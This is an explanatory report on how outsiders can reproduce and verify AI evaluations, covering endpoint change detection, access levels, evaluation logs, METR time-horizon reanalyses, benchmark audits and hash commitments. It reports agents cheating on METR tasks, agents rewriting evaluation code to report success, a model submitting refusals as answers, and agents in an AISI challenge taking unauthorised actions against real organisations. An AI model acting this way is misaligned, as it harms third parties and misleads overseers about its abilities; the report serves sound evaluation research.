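A model with a pinned name can still change before its withdrawal date. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can look healthy on the usual measures, such as response time, while the company changes the weights, number format, software or hardware behind it. They monitored one model on several companies' servers and found that its stability differed substantially between companies and over time within a single company.

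To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour. They asked for one token and recorded the probabilities each endpoint reported for the most likely tokens. They then compared the average probabilities in each batch of 24 samples with those in the next 24. Because these probabilities always fluctuate a little, they flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

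There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, which an outsider might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights.

The team found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. At the average rate it would have found about six, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably more stable than most, but such a strict threshold would miss small changes. No one has confirmed the 37 changes the team did find. Two of the companies it contacted didn't reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

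Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter report token probabilities. A later method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of the reply. It makes use of the near-ties that cause repeated runs to diverge:

1. The monitor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that don't always get the same first token. On these prompts, two or more tokens are almost exactly tied.
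2. It sends the selected prompts 50 times each to record which tokens appear and how often.
3. It then sends each prompt three more times every day. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one token wins every time.

The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days in this way and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI, the host, had publicly explained one of them. On 29 January 2026, it began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Anyone who repeated a test of the smaller model there in February without reading the announcement would have got a score for the larger one.

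This method costs about 50 cents a year per endpoint, even with hourly checks. By contrast, a volunteer project called DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. With cheap monitoring, an evaluator can detect when an endpoint has changed and a re-run would no longer repeat the original evaluation, but can't identify the cause or bring back the old model. The monitoring also has to be running before the change happens.

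Temporary faults in a provider's systems can make results impossible to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. A 200-question test run at that peak would have had about 32 affected answers, which a re-run after the repair could not reproduce.

### The tested version was never public

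Developers often let outside organisations test a model before its release, and the version tested may never be available to others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that the later checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated cyberattack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

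On its own, that result is weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better. Suppose the earlier checkpoint failed all ten of its attempts and the later one succeeded in three of its ten. If the two were equally good, three successes in 20 attempts would all come from the later checkpoint about one time in ten.

Two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview were tested under the same name, which confused a dispute over whether the model was really better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some of those who saw little difference were relying on tests of the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the earlier trend,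 compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Both sides could cite accurate scores for "Mythos Preview", and nobody outside the testing organisations could rerun the early version to settle the matter.

Testers may also use a released model with its safeguards switched off. In one cybersecurity evaluation, AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse. This makes sense for measuring what the model can do, but a member of the public who tries the same tasks on the ordinary version may get refusals and learn little about its ability.

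This prevents anyone who wasn't invited from doing the same three checks that withdrawal prevents. Outsiders can run the test on the released model, but that would check a different claim.

### The questions are secret

Evaluators keep test items private so that developers don't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some items are also dangerous to publish. For example, a test of whether a model can write a working attack on real software may contain details that help an attacker.

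MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, shows the drawbacks of both public and private test items. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Epoch AI published 22 of the 25 programs and kept three private. The original programs are all open-source, so a model may have seen their code in training, and the benchmark's developers can't rule out that this raised the scores. But keeping programs private makes the score harder to check. If every program counts equally, an outsider who repeats the 22 public ones can only narrow the overall score to a 12-point range, because the model may have solved anywhere from none to all of the other three.

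Some tests are entirely closed. For its comparison of cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI used results from an internal test at the security company XBOW, but could not confirm any details beyond those that XBOW had published. Irregular, the company that built another private test, CyScenarioBench, did confirm that scores reported by different developers were comparable. That is useful, but readers have to trust Irregular's statement.

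Keeping the test questions secret prevents outsiders from re-running or reimplementing an evaluation, since both require the original questions. It usually prevents re-grading too, because the outputs tend to reveal the questions. Outsiders can still recompute the overall score if the owner publishes the mark for each item, identified by a number instead of its text. Cryptographic methods can allow further checks without revealing the questions. Outsiders can also attempt a replication with their own questions, but if the scores differ, they can't compare the two sets to see whether theirs was harder.

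### Ten repeats of one task

Repeating a written test is usually cheap, as Angermeir and colleagues found, but long agent tasks cost much more. A model worked for 19 days without human help on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, and that single run cost $2,600.

Repeating one of the largest tasks ten times would cost an outsider $26,000. The runs would take 190 days one after another, or 19 days if the provider allowed all ten at once. No model has solved any of these tasks, so all ten runs would most likely fail. But ten failures would not rule out a success rate of one in four, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in 20.

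A medium-sized task is much easier to repeat. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Ten repeats would cost about $2,500 and take under a week.

An outsider who saves money by re-running an evaluation with fewer tokens may get a lower score that doesn't contradict the original. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its network simulations, so ten attempts by one model can use a billion. It believes performance would probably keep improving with more tokens, especially for recent models. For a set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and says the results understate what the models can do.

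Waiting for prices to fall doesn't necessarily make an evaluation easier to repeat. Claude Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same MirrorCode tasks, but evaluators can't verify the older model's score by running the newer one. Newer models can also cost more, as GPT-5.5 does at three times the cost of GPT-5. AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps evaluators avoid wasting runs by continuing to test where the results are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

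Cost mainly limits re-runs, reimplementations and replications. Recomputation costs almost nothing, and re-grading is cheap unless people have to read long transcripts.

### Websites and software change

An agent's score also depends on the software and websites it uses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which OpenAI's model looked for security flaws in real software. The model found one that Irregular reproduced in several versions of a server program, including the latest at the time. Once the maker fixes the flaw, the same attack will fail on the latest version, even if the model hasn't changed. To repeat the test, an outsider needs the exact old version and the same configuration. In another test, for example, Irregular had switched off one of a browser's main protections.

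Outsiders usually can't keep and reinstall a live website as they can old software. If an agent is tested on finding the cheapest train ticket to Paris, the right answer may change within the hour, and next year the site may have a different layout or block automated visitors.

One AISI evaluation should not be repeated exactly. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it and has since changed the security of its test environment, so even AISI would now run the challenge under different conditions.

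Evaluation tools and settings change too. OpenAI scheduled its service for building and grading evaluations to close on 30 November 2026 and told users to move to another program. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its interface, so running a test that calls for temperature zero now produces an error there. Anthropic's newer models reject the setting even through older versions.

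These changes prevent exact re-runs and make the results of reimplementations hard to interpret. Recomputation still works, and so does re-grading from transcripts, unless the grader has to look up the correct answer on a site that has since changed. A replication may even benefit from a new environment, because a claim that an agent can buy train tickets should also hold on a redesigned website.

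### What different kinds of access allow

Several of these obstacles depend on what a developer is willing to share. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access to a model. With black-box access, outsiders can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. "De facto white-box" access lets outsiders run any process on the model through the developer's systems without copying its weights, while white-box access is unrestricted.

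The table lists the public endpoint separately from private black-box access. Its last row covers records, which none of the four levels includes.

| Access | What an outsider can do with it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Test the released model, subject to its safeguards and rate limits | Unreleased versions and the model's ability without safeguards |
| Private endpoint | Test a version before release, sometimes without refusals | The model's internal workings |
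| Grey-box | Measure token probabilities, which can make estimates more precise | Retraining the model to look for hidden abilities |
| De facto white-box | Study or retrain the model on the company's systems | A copy that remains after access ends |
| Weights | Run the model on chosen hardware, now or years later | The developer's original outputs and marks |
| Internal records | Recompute and re-grade the developer's score | New outputs |

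Information and time matter as well. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels that combine depth of model access with amount of information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They propose these levels because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly.

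Time is a separate limit, and it can be the tightest. The outside evaluators AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, too short for a 19-day MirrorCode run.

### The dispute over wider access

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access would help outside testers miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. A model may refuse a task it could do, or perform badly because the tester has set it up poorly. Testers who can see the model's reasoning or retrain it are more likely to notice these problems. Testers who have time to repeat a surprising result and look for a bug are less likely to overstate a risk. If testers kept access to a version after its successor came out, they could rerun evaluations independently, which would make it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

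This argument is plausible, but Charnock and colleagues don't count how many dangers limited access has caused outsiders to miss, or how many false alarms it has led them to raise. Tlaie and Farrell reach similar conclusions, but Tlaie is an author of both papers, so the second isn't independent support.

Developers have several reasons for caution:

- **Theft.** Someone with the weights could copy the model. Token probabilities alone can reveal details of its size and design.
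- **Misuse.** A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, or leak ways round the safeguards on the public version.
- **Confidentiality.** Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.
- **Staff time.** Someone has to negotiate the terms, prepare the access and supervise it, often in the weeks just before a release.

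Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a single contact person for the evaluators. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer testing on the company's premises but consider it unfeasible for now. The incident at AISI shows that harm is possible even when the tester is a well-intentioned government institute. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside organisations that run higher-risk tests of its Astra model.

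Most of this dispute is about finding new dangers, while checking a published score usually requires much less access. To re-run a test, outsiders need black-box access to the tested version, the questions and settings, and enough time. A company may have a good reason to withhold its weights, but that doesn't justify withholding the file of marks, which is all outsiders need to recount the score. The difficult cases are tests of a model without its safeguards, because re-running them requires access to the riskiest version of the model.

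### What money or permission could restore

Outsiders with enough money can pay for an evaluation, though a long run still takes time. The owner of secret questions can let a trusted outsider run the test or read the questions under supervision. A developer could also give outsiders access to an unreleased checkpoint, but only if it kept a copy.

A retired model may become available again. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available, but it has committed to preserving their weights and hopes to make past models public again. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A regulator or a wealthy customer might be able to regain access to a retired model in this way. The restored model could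 still give different scores if the company runs it with different software, chips or hidden instructions, so the company has to preserve those details along with the weights.

Some obstacles to repeating an evaluation are permanent. If nobody monitored an endpoint during a given period, outsiders may never learn whether it changed then. A transcript isn't enough to recreate a live website as it was on the day of a test. A deleted checkpoint can't be tested again, and once secret questions have leaked into training data, a later model's score on them no longer measures the same thing.

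## Recomputing results from retained records

Outsiders who have a good record of a test can recompute the published score without help from the people who ran the test, even long after the company has withdrawn the model. Sometimes they find that a different score is easier to defend.

### What an evaluation log contains

Inspect, an open-source program from AISI for running evaluations, writes a log each time someone runs a test. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the documentation for the format, lists its fields. An outsider checking the developer's claim of 172 correct answers out of 200 would mainly use these:

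| Field | What it holds | What the outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the run finished or stopped with an error | That the run finished |
| `eval` | The task, the model's name and the time | That they match the published claim |
| `plan` | The steps that produced the answers, and the model settings | Temperature, length limit and so on |
| `samples` | Each question, with the model's output, the right answer and the mark | The 200 marks |
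| `reductions` | One combined mark per question, if the model answered it several times | How the evaluator combined the attempts |
| `results` | The overall scores | Whether they agree with the marks |
| `stats` | The number of tokens the model used | Signs of answers cut short |
| `error` | The error message, if the run failed | Why it stopped |

By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The raw requests can show whether the evaluator's program sent a setting such as reasoning effort, but not whether the host applied it. The log records the model by name, which doesn't prove which weights produced the answers.

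To get from the log to the headline score, the outsider would:

1. Check that the status is "success" and that the log has one sample for every question and attempt.
2. Compare the task, model name and settings with the published description.
3. Read the mark for each question, along with any error. Inspect can list these without opening the full samples, which helps because a log can take up several gigabytes.
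4. If the model answered each question several times, combine the marks by the rule the evaluator described.
5. Calculate the overall score and compare it with the `results` field.

In the example, step 5 gives 170 while `results` says 172, which exposes the counting error.

Inspect has a function for recalculating scores, but using it is a "push button" reproduction and may repeat the original mistake. If the evaluator wrote a custom scoring formula, the function also has to run the evaluator's code, which UK AISI advises doing only with trusted logs. Reading the marks and counting them separately avoids both problems.

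The evaluator can also correct a log. If the developer accepts that 4 of the 170 answers were wrong, it can change those marks in Inspect. Inspect keeps the old marks, records the editor's name and reason, and recalculates the total. Readers can then see both totals, 170 and 166, and decide whether they agree with the change. Another command exports the run's settings to a file that anyone can use to repeat the run if the model is still available.

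### Three levels of retention

Few evaluators publish a complete log, and what outsiders can recompute depends on how much they get.

| What the evaluator keeps | What outsiders can work out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The final score | A rough margin of error, if they know the number of questions | Whether anyone miscounted |
| The mark for each item and attempt | The score, other ways of averaging it, a paired comparison with another run, the stability of a ranking | Whether each mark was right |
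| Full transcripts | All of the above, plus new marks from another grader | What the model would do on another run |

The transcripts should include the grader's input, instructions and decision. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend saving all three because graders themselves often cause misleading scores. They also report that some prominent leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs with their scores.

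### Changing METR's results without new runs

METR publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

METR gives each model 228 tasks, mostly in software, and tries each task several times. It then fits a curve to the marks:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

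Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls this a mistake and says fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A flatter curve raises a strong model's horizon because METR has few tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. The curve drops to 50% at 4 hours if β = 1 and at 5.7 hours if β = 0.8. METR already had all the marks, so it could correct the horizons without rerunning any model.

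METR then tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, with particular attention to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours:

- Other curve shapes lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few optimisation tasks at which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
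- Allowing for errors in the human times might lower the horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR considers this estimate very uncertain.

In another test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had originally failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened the curve. Removing them made the curve fall more steeply.

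Most of these changes lowered recent horizons but generally left them within METR's published confidence intervals, which often range from half the estimate to double it. METR thinks its choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than its choice of curve. Reproducing its "12 hours" figure exactly therefore confirms METR's arithmetic, but the figure is still an imprecise measurement.

Outsiders have been able to check METR's results because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its code and raw data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the University of California, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the data to recreate METR's chart for 26 models. They then questioned METR's assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs to complete it.

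They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In other words, 30-minute tasks were not much harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

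Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach by repeatedly hiding about a fifth of the groups of related tasks and predicting the hidden results from the rest. Both of their models predicted better on average than the METR method they were compared with, on all 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, which depends on comparing horizons with release dates.

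The marks also showed that repeated attempts at the same task add less information than METR's method assumes. If attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Once a model has failed a task three times, a fourth failure is likely, so an evaluator with money to spare would learn more from new tasks than from extra attempts.

Other reanalyses show where the data are thin. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models had reached in 2025. METR has since enlarged the suite, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. In the discussion of another post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant pointed out that outsiders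 can't tell how much people's times varied, because the public files give only one human time per task.

### Three time horizons for one model

Everyone accepted the marks in these reanalyses, but with GPT-5.6 Sol the marks were the problem. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes.

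To find such attempts, METR searches its runs with language models and keywords as well as by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. It must then decide how to count them. R&D World reports the results of three choices:

| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) |
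| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, far more than the 20% difference caused by METR's modelling mistake. METR said it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the job it was given. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it may not be able to do. Leaving those attempts out removed the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a model this strong. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

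None of this could have come from the final scores alone. If METR had recorded each cheating attempt as an ordinary failure and deleted the transcript, outsiders could have reproduced the 11.3-hour figure without learning that it depended on a disputed choice.

### A ranking that resampling undid

A ranking can be fragile even when nobody disputes the scores. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own comparison of eight open models. He had given each model the same prompts several times, asked it to list the rules and other parts it found in each prompt, and ranked the models by how consistent their lists were.

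He measured consistency by dividing the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either. If one run lists A, B and C and another lists B, C and D, the lists share two of four items, so the score is 0.5. The most consistent model averaged 0.96 and the least consistent 0.39.

To see how much the ranking depended on the choice of prompts, Sarkar drew a new set at random from the prompts he had used, allowing repeats. He scored all eight models on the new set, ranked them again, and repeated the process 10,000 times. This technique, called a bootstrap, needs no new model runs.

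The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the four in the middle kept theirs in 27% to 48%. So the table reliably showed which model was least consistent, but not which was most consistent. The top model had only three usable prompts, and the second-placed model had 22. Sarkar notes that keeping an exact place is a strict test, since a model can slip from fourth to fifth and still be clearly better than the last.

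The ranking also depended on a choice that Sarkar made but did not record. He had tested some prompts more than once and had to decide which results to keep. One rule was to keep the results from the round of tests with the larger budget, and another was to keep the earliest results. Switching between these rules changed the results for four of the eight models. It also changed the share of cases in which every run gave the same items, from about 28% to 20%.

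Four of the eight models were no longer available by the time of the audit, two months after the last measurements. Sarkar could still check accuracy because he had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs and knew which rules he had marked in the prompts. About one in five of the items that the models' outputs presented as copied matched nothing he had marked. He says half of the paper would be unfalsifiable if he had kept only summary tables.

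It was a small study of an unusual task, so it doesn't show how often other rankings would fail the same test. But the test takes almost no work once someone has the mark for each item, and anyone who publishes a leaderboard could run it.

### What transcripts add

An agent can pass a task without doing it, or fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which some agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts and others altered the evaluation code to always report success. The final scores do not distinguish these attempts from honest successes.

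Failures can also mislead. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Refusals usually count as failures too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites an AISI study of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had submitted refusals as its answers to about 30% of its tasks. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that the model couldn't do those tasks.

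Kirgis and colleagues studied one benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, in detail. An agent acts as a customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and looking up and changing bookings in a database. It has to follow the airline's written policy. The researchers scored each of 13 models by the share of tasks its agent completed on all five attempts.

They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse than less capable ones, since either pattern suggests a faulty task. They then gave two language models the full transcript, the agent's final submission and the official answer, but not the recorded mark, and asked whether the attempt should have passed. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

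Half of the 50 tasks had faults. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving out these 25 tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Removing any 25 tasks that nobody passes would roughly double the score, so the doubling alone doesn't justify the correction. The size of the change implies that agents completed the faulty tasks on all five attempts only about 1.6% of the time. The correction is justified only if the faults are real, and there is good evidence that they are, because another team had already found many of the same problems independently. But the search began with tasks that agents failed, which made it more likely to find unfair failures than false passes, so the new score could still be too high.

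The same transcripts also revealed, without any new conversations, a difference between models that the benchmark's score doesn't measure. Customers often push for refunds they aren't entitled to, and 13 of the 25 sound tasks included a customer who did. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

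Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do most of it, but the model makes mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking its judgements against human ones, preferably on transcripts other than those used to write its instructions. They accept that the method is imperfect but argue that it costs less than running more evaluations. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, proposes a common procedure, which researchers have so far lacked.

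There is still little evidence on how much transcripts help an automated search for flaws. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, adding full transcripts raised the share of known flaws that one model found in ScienceAgentBench from 83.3% to 91.7%. Those percentages could be 10 and 11 flaws out of 12, so the gain may be a single flaw. Results were inconsistent on a second benchmark, where only transcript summaries were available.

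### Recomputable and still wrong

The main objection to relying on recomputation is that a score can be perfectly recomputable and still be wrong. OpenAI found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

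- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
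- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which means much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit also couldn't show how often tests elsewhere in the benchmark accepted wrong solutions.

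Other scores were too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Recomputing the score for that problem would find no error, even though the model had passed partly from memory.

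Recomputation can't catch such faults, but people often use saved records to find them. OpenAI used o3's results from 64 runs to choose which problems to inspect, and GPT-5.2's saved reasoning helped show that the model had seen some of the material before. On τ-Bench, the researchers found the faulty tasks through the pattern of failures, and the transcripts helped them see what was wrong.

Records also make a fault easier to repair once someone has found it. Anyone with the mark for each problem can leave out the 82 faulty ones and recalculate the scores of old models, including those nobody can run any more. Someone with only the totals could not correct the old scores.

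A saved record can suggest where to look for a fault in an evaluation, but confirming the fault may take an expert or a new experiment. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified had to judge whether the problem descriptions and tests made sense, and no record of model runs could have replaced that judgment. To find out how widely models had memorised the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, which required access to those models.

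### Missing runs and altered logs

The checks described so far also assume that the log is accurate and complete. UK AISI warns users that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". Inspect keeps a history when someone changes a mark with its editing function, but a developer could change the file another way and leave no history. If a developer changed the marks on four wrong answers to "correct" this way, an outsider's count would match the false total.

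Full transcripts make this sort of alteration harder. If the developer changes only the score, an outsider who re-grades the answer will notice that it doesn't match, so the developer has to rewrite the answer too. Inspect also saves the ID that the model's host gives each response, which an evaluator could ask the host to look up. This check is useful when the host is a separate company, but less so when a developer tests its own model on its own servers, because the developer would be confirming its own records.

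Publishing only the best of several runs is easier than altering a log, and every published file can be genuine. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, the best of five runs would on average score at least 1.7 points above a typical run, and the best of 20 at least 2.8 points above. An outsider could recompute the published score and re-grade every answer without finding anything wrong.

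Independent evaluators also choose what to publish. METR says readers shouldn't treat its list of time horizons as complete, and that it publishes an estimate once it can stand behind it. This policy is sensible, but it may make awkward results less likely to appear. For its post on Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. The published post is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't know whether the review removed anything.

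An evaluator can reduce these doubts by listing every run it started, including crashed and abandoned ones, and explaining why it excluded any from its results. An outsider would still need separate evidence, such as the host's usage records, to confirm that the list is complete. A cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal made at the time of the run, can expose later changes to a log but can't reveal a run that was never sealed.

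## Checking a result without seeing the model or the test questions

Suppose an evaluator has written 200 new science questions and keeps them secret so that nobody can train on them. A developer lets the evaluator test its model but won't release the weights. The evaluator announces a score of 86%, and a government office has to decide whether to rely on it. The office wants assurance that this model gave these answers to these questions, but it can't see the model or the questions.

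### Why both sides want privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem in which the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to hide. They argue that the usual arrangement protects only the developer. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's endpoint, the developer keeps the weights private but receives every question. Some companies offer not to keep these requests, but evaluators cannot check that they don't. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back their fully private one.

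A developer that knows the test can also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

There are two good arguments against hiding the test from the developer. The first is that evaluators make mistakes, which are harder for others to correct when the questions are hidden. The second is that developers can help evaluators. After reading the report of an early outside audit, Anthropic's staff realised they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept both points but suggest other remedies, such as accrediting evaluators and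 telling them more about the model. They argue for hiding the test mainly on the basis of incentives, which seems fair because an evaluator could rarely prove that a developer had misused its questions.

### Sealing the files in advance

The easiest protection is a *hash commitment*, which uses a hash function to turn a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a very different one. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of the word "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

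For the 200 secret questions, it would work like this:

1. Before the test, the evaluator puts the questions, right answers and grading code in one file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. The random number stops people from guessing the contents and confirming the guess by hashing it.
2. The developer publishes a hash of its weights.
3. After the run, but before announcing a score, the evaluator publishes the hash of a second file, which holds the 200 outputs and marks.
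4. A year later, the evaluator hands both files to the government office. The office hashes them and compares the results with the published hashes.

If the evaluator had swapped four awkward questions or changed four marks in the meantime, the hashes would no longer match.

The evaluator can also reveal only some of the questions. It makes an entry for each question, containing the question, its output, its mark and a random number. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. Publishing that last hash commits the evaluator to all 200 entries. To reveal an entry later, it shows that entry and about eight of the intermediate hashes. The office could pick 20 entries at random and mark them itself. In the running example the grader wrongly accepted 4 answers, and a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 35% of the time. A small sample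 is therefore useful for finding common faults but will often miss rare ones.

All of this takes little computing and works for a model of any size, but it only proves that the files haven't changed since the evaluator sealed them. The questions may already have been poor and the grader too lenient, or the evaluator may have run the test five times and sealed the best run. It also doesn't tie the outputs to the weights, so the developer could publish the hash of one model and use another to produce the answers.

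### Comparing an endpoint's answers with a reference

Users can investigate a possible swap by comparing text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten continuations of each of 25 short prompts from the system under suspicion and the same number from a trusted copy. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same token. They then calculated

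D = (average within the reference) + (average within the endpoint) − 2 × (average between the two)

Suppose two continuations from the same source match in 20 of 50 positions on average, but two from different sources match in only 15. Then D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To check whether chance could produce a value as large as 10, the tester can shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint" many times and recalculate D each time.

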